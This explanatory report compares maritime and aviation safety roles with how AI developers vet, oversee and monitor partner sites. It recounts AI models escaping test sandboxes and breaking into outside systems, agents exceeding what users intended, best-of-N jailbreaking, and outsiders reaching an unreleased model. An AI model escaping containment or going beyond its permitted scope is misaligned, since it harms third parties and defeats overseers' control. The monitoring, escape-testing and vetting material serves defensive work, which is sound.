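The NTSB faulted the captain for dismissing his officers' suggestions, and concluded that poor company oversight had contributed to the sinking. Eight of the nine other operators it surveyed contacted their captains or monitored routing and weather messages. It recommended that TOTE set up a formal process for providing independent weather routing, helping to plan voyages and tracking ships. It also said that designated persons should monitor their vessels throughout each voyage. One man with 25 ships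 could not have done that alone, so the recommendation implies more staff or a shared watch.

The company did not scapegoat its designated person, at least in the official findings. According to PassageMaker, the Coast Guard's board recommended a civil penalty against TOTE Services and no criminal prosecutions.

### Four other named safety roles

Companies in other industries must also name one responsible person, whose powers vary by industry. The table compares four such roles with the designated person. The scores are judgements based on the main European or American rules for each role, and national laws add to those rules.

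| Role | Access to top management | Independence | Power to stop work | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated person, shipping | Strong: a direct line | Partial: may not normally audit their own area, but has no protection from dismissal | None: the master decides on board | Strong in Britain: up to two years in prison |
| Qualified Person, who releases medicine batches in the EU | Partial: a senior appointment, with no guaranteed line to the top | Partial: the law sets the duties and qualifications, but the company pays the salary | Strong: no batch goes on sale without this person's certification | Strong: authorities can suspend the person, and national law can add penalties |
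| Person responsible for regulatory compliance, EU medical devices | Weak: the rules set no reporting line | Partial: the company may not penalise the person for doing the job properly | Partial: must ensure checks before release, with no express veto | Varies by country |
| Accountable executive, U.S. airlines | Strong: this person is top management | None: runs the business as well | Strong: final authority over operations, money and staff | Partial: answers for safety, but penalties fall mainly on the airline |
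| Data protection officer, EU | Strong: reports to the highest level | Strong: takes no instructions on the job, and the company may not dismiss the person for doing it | None: advises and monitors | Weak: the company answers for breaches |

None of these roles is strong in every column. Independence and power are hard to combine, because a person who can stop the business is usually part of running it. The data protection officer can tell the board that a project is unlawful but cannot stop it. An airline's accountable executive has the power to ground every aircraft, but also has to explain the lost revenue.

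U.S. rules require an airline's accountable executive to appoint managers who run the safety management system day to day and report back on it. An AI developer could divide the work the same way, between a senior executive who controls the money and a designated person who monitors the sites.

The Qualified Person has a narrow power to decide whether one batch of medicine can be released, and the batch can wait in a warehouse for the signature. A model test also has a clear beginning, so a developer could require a signature before each new configuration runs without safeguards. A chat assistant that answers customers all day is more like a ship at sea, because somebody has to be able to intervene after it has started.

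### What AI developers have

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the officer approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, receives reports that staff are breaking it, and must tell the board about serious cases. The officer has similar access to the designated person's, and more power. But these duties mainly concern models and company policy, and do not include monitoring testing firms or customers' sites. The officer is also less independent than the designated person. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he helped run the research he had to approve.

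OpenAI gives comparable work to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee can take several weeks to review a release carefully, but a test engineer who finds an open network at 3 a.m. needs one person to call.

Developers also send engineers, often called *forward-deployed engineers*, to work with important customers. These engineers know more about a site than anyone else at the developer, because they connect the model to the customer's systems and see how staff use it. But their main task is usually to make the product work for the customer, and an engineer who halts a project may upset both the developer and the customer. TOTE's shore engineers were in a similar position. They dealt with El Faro's captain from day to day, but under the operations manual he did not report to them, and a known fault in the anemometer went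 unrepaired. A developer could make better use of its engineers by requiring them to report safety problems to someone outside the sales and product teams.

The EU AI Act creates a third kind of role, the *authorised representative*. A developer based outside the EU must generally appoint one inside it before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from regulators. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking its duties, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This duty, which few safety officers in any industry have, gives the representative some leverage. But the representative works mainly with documents and may never speak to anyone at a partner site.

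All of these jobs therefore lack two features of a good designated person: a defined role as a contact for staff at partner sites and a legal right to halt work there. The engineers and the scaling officer also lack the data protection officer's legal protection from dismissal. A developer can supply most of these features itself by writing them into one job description and into its contracts.

### A model job description

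Suppose a developer has 40 partner sites. In a typical week, 10 are running tests or launching a product and each need five hours of attention, and the other 30 need one hour each. The total is 80 hours, enough work for a designated person and one full-time deputy. These figures and those in the job description are invented, and a developer would have to adjust them.

1. The designated person reports to the chief executive, meets the chair of the board privately every three months, and can write to the board at any time without permission.
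2. Only the board can appoint or dismiss the designated person. Pay does not depend on sales, research results or release dates.
3. Candidates need three years of senior experience in secure computing, safety-critical operations or model testing, and must have taken part in an audit of another organisation.
4. The designated person has no other job. The company adds a full-time deputy for every 20 further sites.
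5. The designated person can suspend a site's access to a model immediately. The chief executive can reverse this only in writing, with a copy to the board.
6. At a site that the developer cannot switch off, the designated person can request a stop, withhold new model versions and report a refusal to the board. A hospital first switches to its agreed way of working without the system.
7. The designated person can spend $500,000 a year on urgent repairs at sites without further approval.
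8. Anyone who reports a problem gets an answer within five working days.
9. The company pays for legal defence and insurance, except where the designated person has lied or concealed a danger.

The fifth and seventh points are the main departures from the ISM Code. With the seventh, TOTE's designated person could have bought an anemometer.

Each site also needs a counterpart employed by the site operator. At a testing firm, this should be an engineer who understands the network rather than the customer's account manager. The counterpart should be able to stop a test without asking a manager or the developer, and should have a deputy for every shift. A 72-hour test should not start unless someone is on the rota for every hour. The contract should also let any employee at the site go directly to the designated person, and forbid the operator from punishing anyone who does. Irregular's account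 of its 2026 incidents does not name anyone as responsible for the promised fixes, so its customers could start by asking who is responsible.

A test can run, and go wrong, at any hour, but a 40-hour work week covers less than a quarter of the week. After Anthropic discovered the break-ins, a weekend passed before it warned Irregular, and neither company has said whether other developers' models kept running there in the meantime.

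The developer should give all site staff one telephone number to call on nights and weekends. Whoever answers must be able to cut off a model's access, and should do so before asking for details. The caller gives only the site's name and the problem. If nobody answers within five minutes, the call goes to a deputy and then to the chief executive. Six trained people could each be on call one week in six. If the designated person's office has fewer than six, the security team could supply the rest.

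The developer should test this route often and without warning. A test call succeeds only if the person on duty cuts off a dummy model within 15 minutes. If the developer makes one call a month and all 12 in a year succeed, the results are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. One call a month from each of the 40 sites makes 480 a year, and if all of those succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%. That calculation assumes that the calls fail independently, which they won't if everyone on the rota is away for the same holiday, so some of the calls should take place on New Year's Day.

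## Checking a partner and its site before giving access

A designated person can cut off a careless partner, but by then the model may already have done harm. The developer loses little by refusing before it gives access, and it can base that decision on two checks. An *organisation check* establishes who the partner is, what it wants the model for and whether its staff are competent. A *site check* establishes whether the installation where the model will run is set up as agreed.

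A partner can pass either check and fail the other. Irregular had specialist staff and four leading developers as customers, so it would probably have passed an organisation check even though its test machines were connected to the internet. A criminal gang could pass a site check by running a sealed network. Developers also get their own installations wrong. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal tests and found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere.

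### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. It gave a preview to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, under the name Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that it later invited about 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare companies. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

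In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. A *red team* is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. An *API key* is a password that a program uses to reach the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
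|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the U.S. government |
| Evidence required | Identity and a description of the work | Also proof of experience, such as a testing accreditation | Also proof of authority to test such systems |
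| Controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | 2 days | 2 weeks | None |

Giving an applicant the wrong tier of access could have serious consequences. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated attacks. Under the ordinary safeguards, classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded in 4 attempts with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access, so an applicant that lied to get into the middle tier would gain a very capable attack tool.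 Refusing honest applicants also does harm, because they could use the access to find flaws in their own systems. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in theirs between April and July.

Anthropic asks for evidence of identity and experience, and prefers sources it can look up itself, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it accepts an applicant's word for several security controls. These include outbound network controls, which determine what outside addresses a machine can reach and are what went wrong at Irregular.

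A signed statement does little to separate good applicants from bad ones, because nearly everyone will sign. Suppose 10% of applicants lack working network controls, and 90% of those sign anyway, some of them in good faith. If every other applicant signs too, about 9% of those who signed still lack the controls. A test that catches 95% of the faulty networks and passes all the sound ones would cut this to about 0.5%. The statement is still useful because it makes it easier to remove a partner later for breaking its word.

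Anthropic also enforces some controls through software, so they don't depend on anyone's honesty. For Defense Access, its console allows only API keys that expire within seven days. Customers in the two higher tiers must turn API keys off. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. If a customer exceeds its tier's user limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

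The organisation check also covers whom the work is for. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons it might reject an organisation, including the risk that someone diverts the model to another use, the risk that a government compels the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses its access on behalf of clients.

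Existing members faced less scrutiny. Glasswing partners moved into the highest tier without new approval for the models they already used, and customers already in the verification programme kept their security terms for the access they already had. This avoids interrupting useful work, but two organisations using the same model may have met different standards. Anthropic could have set a deadline for older members to meet the new requirements.

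OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that gives cybersecurity researchers more permissive versions of OpenAI's models, and point out that it doesn't cover other kinds of testing. SecurityBrief reports a requirement for hardware-backed passkeys, which store a login on a physical device so that nobody can copy it remotely. A passkey is good evidence that the approved person is logging in, but OpenAI can't use it to check the network that person then connects to the model.

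### Matching controls to the kind of access

A firm that only sends prompts to a model poses different risks from one that can retrain it, so the two need different checks. In a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues rated each kind of access against each kind of risk in a matrix. They rated a risk high if an attack would be much harder without that access. They also listed controls for the risks and assigned each one to the developer or to both sides jointly. The table pairs some of their high ratings with one control each.

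| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Example of a control | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Bypassing the model's safety controls | A time limit on adversarial testing | Both |
| Reading the model's internal workings | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure hardware for handling the weights | Developer |
| Changing the model's internal workings | Tampering; bypassing safety controls; use in attacks; access that outlasts the job | Further training only inside a sandbox | Developer |
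| Seeing the training data | Reconstructing the model's capabilities; accidental exposure | Access only for those who need it | Developer |
| Connecting tools and networks | Access that outlasts the job | Logins that expire automatically | Developer |

The matrix makes it harder to treat access as something a partner either has or lacks. Its ratings draw on published research, three workshops and consultations with experts, with 39 experts taking part overall. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They rate changing a model's internal workings as the riskiest kind of access, partly because it allows tampering, but their list of controls has no separate entry for tampering.

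A more important gap is that the work leaves out harm that begins with the model's own behaviour. It concentrates on people who steal or misuse a model and on human mistakes. The matrix has no accidental-exposure rating for the tools and networks around a model, and none of the listed controls specifically checks that the testing firm's network is sealed. The work came out in May 2026, before anyone had discovered the break-ins from Irregular's machines. A developer could still use the matrix to decide how thoroughly to check an organisation, but would need something else to check its site.

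### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, unauthorised people reportedly got into Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor's systems. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) describes them as a private online community that looks for unreleased models. They used access associated with someone who worked for the contractor, and guessed the model's location from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier releases. They began using the model the day Anthropic announced it. Shane Fry, the technology chief of RunSafe Security, said they had reportedly needed only to change a model name.

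Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the guess to an earlier theft of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Attackers had entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used. LiteLLM had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. The people who reached Mythos used it only for simple tasks such as building websites, apparently to avoid attention.

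Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, but they differ over whether the contractor's worker let colleagues in or an outside group used the worker's access. In either case, vetting the Glasswing partners could not have prevented the incident, because the access came through a contractor that, as far as the two articles show, worked for Anthropic rather than for a partner. A partner's contractors could create the same risk. For example, a bank that passes every check may employ a support firm whose staff can log in to the same systems.

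A simple site check would have helped. Anthropic could have logged in with the contractor's account, requested a model the contractor did not need, and seen whether the system refused. If the server checks each account's permission for each model, an outsider should gain nothing by guessing a model's name.

Anthropic's October rules address part of the problem. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply in its own name, and in the upper two tiers a customer can add only people from the team named in its application. These rules apply to customers, but the reported gap in April was at one of Anthropic's own contractors.

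### What Anthropic asked of testing partners in August

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published practices for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. It had asked every such firm to commit to them. The practices are mainly a site check, and most respond to a specific failure in the incidents at Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute or OpenAI.

By default, every cybersecurity test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's own API, and the API keys must stay outside the sandbox so the model can't take them. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the firm to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

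The firm should then verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. This is the check that nobody made at Irregular.

Trying to reach a website from the test machine will reveal an open connection but not a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore asks firms to have the model under test examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

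Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because a test may involve thousands of runs. If a model fails to escape in 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, and a job of 5,000 runs at that rate would produce about 50 escapes. A model working on another task should escape less often than one told to escape, so 50 is probably too high. But no practical number of failed attempts would justify leaving out the other precautions.

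The firm must also confirm that each task is solvable. An offline target can make a test more dangerous as well as useless. When a target is offline or a task has no solution, a model tends to try other ways to finish, and may leave the permitted area to do so.

Each prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. That claim was false at Irregular, and Anthropic thinks it may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction still applies even if someone has set up the network wrongly.

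A monitor given the test's scope should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should stop the test and alert a person. For most evaluations, Anthropic previously ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests ended.

Together these practices would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and a small firm can afford most of them. Their weakness is that Anthropic asks the testing firm to verify its own sandbox and doesn't mention receiving the results. A firm that misunderstood the agreed set-up could check its network against the wrong plan and honestly report a pass. Anthropic could require the firm to send it the log of each failed attempt to reach the internet, which would take almost no effort.

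### Whom the practices leave out

The practices apply in full to partners that run cybersecurity tests with their own software, sandboxes or agents. They do not apply to customers that use a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5. Exempting these customers is reasonable in most cases, because Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked the three attacks it reported in July. The classifiers offer less reassurance about other dangers, since the online pharmacy's assistant can give a wrong dose even when every cybersecurity safeguard is working.

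Leaving out partners that use Mythos 5 to defend their own systems is more worrying. They also run the model without cybersecurity safeguards, often on real networks, where a mistake can do harm without the model first escaping a sandbox. Anthropic said in August that it was developing companion practices for these partners and would share more soon.

Anthropic does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026, although it now offers a newer version of the model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted organisations. The October access programme covers some of the same ground. It requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse, and red teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. But the requirements on the programme's main page mostly concern people, logins and devices. Under them, a partner does not have to test the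 boundaries around the model, write the scope into each prompt or run its own live monitor.

### ValuJet 592 and the duty to check contractors

The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 shows what can happen when a company relies on a contractor's signature. On May 11, 1996, the plane caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its forward cargo hold contained old oxygen generators, small canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they go off.

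A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed the canisters from other ValuJet aircraft. The work cards required its mechanics to fit a safety cap on every unspent canister. SabreTech had no caps, but mechanics signed the cards, and the shipping ticket described the canisters as empty.

SabreTech held a repair certificate from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so in that sense it had passed a check of the organisation. Anyone who opened a box and knew what to look for could have seen the caps were missing. The NTSB, in its 1997 report, blamed SabreTech for preparing and labelling the canisters wrongly and ValuJet for failing to oversee its contract maintenance properly. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

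Before 2015, American rules already made an airline primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft, even if it paid someone else to do the work. That year, the FAA also required airlines to be directly in charge of safety-critical work by outside maintenance providers and to give the agency a list of those providers. An AI developer could ask its partners for the same kind of list. After the Mythos Preview incident, it should also keep a list of its own contractors.

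### A shared audit for airlines

Airlines also have to vet one another. Under a *code-share* agreement, an airline sells seats under its own flight number on an aircraft that another airline operates, so its passengers depend on a crew it doesn't employ. In 1999 Delta suspended its code-share with Korean Air after that airline had a series of crashes. The U.S. government later expected American carriers to audit their foreign partners. Because each carrier did its own audits, much of the work was repeated.

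The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, launched the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. Auditors check an airline against hundreds of standards, and the airline must correct any faults they find before it joins a public register. Registration normally lasts two years. Other airlines can request the audit report and use it instead of sending their own inspectors.

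IATA reports that registered airlines had 1.03 accidents per million flights from 2014 to 2018, against 2.71 for other airlines. In 2019 the gap was smaller, at 0.92 against 1.63. These figures don't establish how much of the difference the audit caused. IATA requires its members to register, and they include many large airlines with newer aircraft and strict national regulators. Those airlines would probably have had fewer accidents even without the audit. IATA also runs the programme whose results it reports. A comparison of the same airlines before and after their first audit would be more convincing.

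Even so, airlines can use the register to check quickly whether a possible partner has met a common standard. AI has no equivalent. Hurel and colleagues found in May 2026 that access decisions were still ad hoc and security expectations inconsistent. Four developers used Irregular, and a shared audit would have spared it from answering four sets of questions.

Sharing an audit also makes it more likely that a fault will go unnoticed. If each audit had a 60% chance of noticing a particular fault, four independent audits would have a 97% chance between them. The developers could spend some of the money they save on making the shared audit more thorough, but every developer would still be exposed to any problem its auditors failed to ask about.

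Developers can avoid most of this risk by sharing the organisation check but each doing their own site check. Similarly, an airline's registration can be valid for two years, but its crew still inspects the aircraft before each flight.

### A checklist before access begins

The checklist is for vetting a testing firm that will run an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. The organisation checks come first because they can rule out an applicant before anyone builds a test environment. The network checks come late because their results are valid only until someone changes the configuration. The numbers are invented, and the checklist doesn't cover repeat audits during a long contract.

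A developer can accept a signed statement when it has no good reason to see the evidence, as with personal background checks, or when the partner is promising something about the future. Every other item on the list needs proof, and the developer should see the result for itself. The designated person gives access only when every item is complete.

| Order | Check | What the developer accepts | Proof or statement |
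|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who owns and runs the firm | A company registry entry that the developer looks up itself | Proof |
| 2 | What the firm wants the model for, and for whom | A description naming every client who will benefit | Statement |
| 3 | Whether the testers are competent | An accreditation confirmed with its issuer, or a redacted report from the past year | Proof |
| 4 | Background checks on each user | Confirmation from a company officer | Statement |
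| 5 | Contractors who can reach the site | A list that matches the site's active accounts, with items 1 to 4 complete for each contractor | Proof |
| 6 | Deletion of data when the job ends | A promise with a date, and a fee for missing it | Statement |
| 7 | Which models each account can reach | The developer tries 10 other model names from the firm's account, and all 10 fail | Proof |
| 8 | When access ends | An expiry date that the developer sets in its own system | Proof |
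| 9 | Whether each task can be solved | A record of a person or a program completing it inside the permitted area | Proof |
| 10 | Whether the prompt states the scope | The exact prompt, which the developer compares with the agreed targets and limits | Proof |
| 11 | Whether the model can break out | Transcripts of at least 300 supervised escape attempts, with the internet off | Proof |
| 12 | Whether the monitor can stop a run | A planted attempt to leave the permitted area, which the monitor stops within 10 seconds | Proof |
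| 13 | Whether the network is sealed | A log from every copy of the environment, showing failed connections by every known route in the hour before the first run | Proof |

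## Seeing what happens at a site from a distance

A test network can pass every check and be open to the internet an hour later. Once access begins, a developer relies on information that comes back from the site. What comes back depends mainly on who runs the computers and who keeps the records. Record-keeping became a commercial dispute in 2026, because many businesses that wanted the newest models could not easily let a developer store their conversations.

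### What each kind of hosting lets the developer see

On its own service, a developer can screen each request as it arrives and store the conversation to search later. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the conversations it stores for businesses by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

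When a cloud company resells the model, what the developer can see depends on the product as well as the cloud. Amazon's customers can get Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data under the same controls as on its own service, or through Amazon Bedrock, where the data stays with AWS. Data on Google's Agent Platform likewise stays with Google. For Bedrock and the service that Google manages, Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the cloud provider as the data processor, meaning that it handles the data on the customer's behalf. If two banks used the same Claude model on Amazon's cloud but through different products, Anthropic might be able to investigate a flagged conversation at only one of them.

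An AI system on a network with no outside connection, such as a closed military network, sends no data back to its developer. The developer could ask the operator to run a fixed set of test questions every month and send the answers on a disk, but would have to trust that the answers came from the installed system.

| Hosting | What the developer can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's service, conversations stored | Requests as they arrive; flagged conversations afterwards | What people do with the answers |
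| Developer's service, zero data retention | Requests as they arrive | Patterns that emerge over days or across accounts |
| Partner cloud that keeps the data | What the cloud company passes on | Conversations, and how well the cloud company reviews them |
| Customer's own storage, scanned by the developer's software | The type of each alert and the customer's reply | The conversations behind the alert |
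| No outside connection | Reports that the operator chooses to send | Everything else |

Even a complete record of conversations doesn't show a developer whether an online pharmacy's staff checked an answer about a dose. The developer also needs daily figures for how many dose answers the AI gave, how many a pharmacist reviewed and how long each review took, or a similar record. If the typical review lasts two seconds, pharmacists aren't reading most of the answers. These figures don't include patients' questions, so the pharmacy could share them even under zero data retention.

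### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Most regulated businesses wanted zero data retention, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers that wanted these models had to accept storage of their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. The data is then deleted automatically, unless there is a safety investigation or a legal reason to keep it. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under the rule, which applies on every cloud that offers them. Older Claude models are still available without retention.

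Anthropic's reason was that filters checking one request at a time miss attacks spread over many. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. The series is easy to recognise even though each prompt looks like a single odd question. Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests can look like an employee's until someone notices that the account is now being used at night for unfamiliar tasks. In September Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

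This is a good argument for storing data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic had not claimed detection required exactly 30 days. A patient attacker could also spread the work over two months.

Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a business lets a new supplier hold its data, it has to notify its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some material, including privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, also comes with rules about who may read it. These customers could tolerate human review of flagged conversations if their own employees did it.

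Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. OpenAI did not, and on August 19 it publicly promised to keep offering zero data retention.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

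Anthropic announced its compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. More than 100 customers helped design it, including eight that belonged to the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest U.S. banks.

A customer first sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. When its staff or software send a request to Claude, the usual classifiers screen it. The system then writes an encrypted record of the exchange to the customer's storage and deletes the temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

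Automated software looks for patterns across these records that suggest attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or agents going beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software would do occasional 15-minute scans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs this software and the data never leaves its environment.

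If the software finds something suspicious, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured safety arguments that Barrett and colleagues recommended. It lists the harm category, case status and IDs of the flagged transcripts, but doesn't include prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi advises customers on the Claude Platform to assign a team that can respond within seven calendar days. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

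A week is a long time to wait for an answer about an ongoing cyberattack. AISI's staff stopped their runs within an hour of an alert, and a customer would be wise to set a similar target for the worst categories. It should also find out early how its reviewers will read flagged conversations. Exame reports that the records are stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, so reviewers may need separate logs with matching ID numbers.

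EFS doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, or session data from Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. Those products can store data elsewhere. EFS also excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the U.S. medical privacy law, so an American hospital or pharmacy may not be able to use EFS for patients' questions.

### OpenAI's version

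OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what it should catch. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and which security tools would detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they look like preparation for an attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

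| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or (in development in August) OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring data, without the conversations | The category and severity of the alert |
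| Who can read a flagged conversation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| What the customer does after an alert | Reviews the transcripts and reports back | May investigate, appeal or share evidence |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that Anthropic involves the customer in the investigation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company uses the signal to decide whether to act, and that customers can share material if they want to appeal. OpenAI therefore depends less on the customer's honesty, but it may have to restrict an account without knowing what the person was doing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

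U.S. law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag for staff to review, even for customers with zero data retention. A company can therefore make a narrow exception for very serious harm without abandoning its general promise.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions used to be further apart. On August 24, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese report on the preview, quoted a comparison by Sanchit Vir Gogia, the chief analyst at Greyhound Research. He said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a scheme that fits Gogia's description of OpenAI's approach.

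### What is lost when customers review their own alerts

How much a developer loses by relying on a customer to investigate an alert depends on who caused it. If a thief is using a stolen password at a bank, the bank wants to stop it as much as the developer does, and its staff know best whether the account's owner is on holiday. If the bank's own agent broke into a supplier's database, the bank has less reason to be frank, because the report could expose it to a lawsuit. If a company's managers told an employee to use the model against a competitor, the company would be investigating its own management.

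The developer also loses the chance to learn from what went wrong. Anthropic changed its explanation of the 2026 break-ins after its researchers reread the transcripts and restarted the models from partway through them. It can't do that with a conversation it isn't allowed to open, and it has agreed not to train its classifiers on customers' material. It couldn't repeat its search of 481 million transcripts if the records were in hundreds of customers' accounts and many had passed the 30-day limit.

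Attacks on several customers at once may be harder to recognise too. Suppose one group steals passwords from 50 companies and makes a few suspicious requests at each. Each security team might consider its own alert minor. Anthropic could notice 50 alerts of the same type in one week, but would need the companies' help to learn whether the same people caused them.

Customers reply that the alternative is worse, because a bank that can't legally show a conversation to Anthropic's staff would use a model without this monitoring, or a competitor's. Large businesses also have experience monitoring their own employees, and staff cleared to read the material. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, argued that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. This is the best point in the scheme's favour, because although a customer can give a misleading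 explanation of an alert, it can't easily prevent the alert or hide it from Anthropic.

Developers can point to their other protections. Anthropic still screens each request with classifiers as it arrives, applies its usage policy, and can take enforcement action. Gogia was more sceptical of OpenAI's scheme, and his doubts apply to both companies. He said that zero data retention had moved the work of investigation to the customer without removing it, and that the hard part was verifying that such a system worked.

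EFS is a clear improvement on zero data retention without any monitoring across requests, but it is weaker than independent review. Developers could partly make up for this weakness, without reading conversations, by comparing how often customers dismiss alerts. Suppose customers in one industry dismiss 80% of alerts as false alarms, and one company has dismissed all 40 of its own. If its alerts were like everyone else's, this would happen by chance about once in 7,500 times. The company may have an innocent reason, such as a large security research team, but the developer should ask why it dismissed them all.

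The developer could also plant invented conversations in the records, with the customer's general consent, and count how many the reviewers recognise. For alerts that implicate the customer, the contract could name an outside lawyer or auditor with the necessary clearance. That person would read the transcripts on the customer's premises and tell the developer only the conclusion.

### Where the rollout stands

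Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried it privately. It works on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

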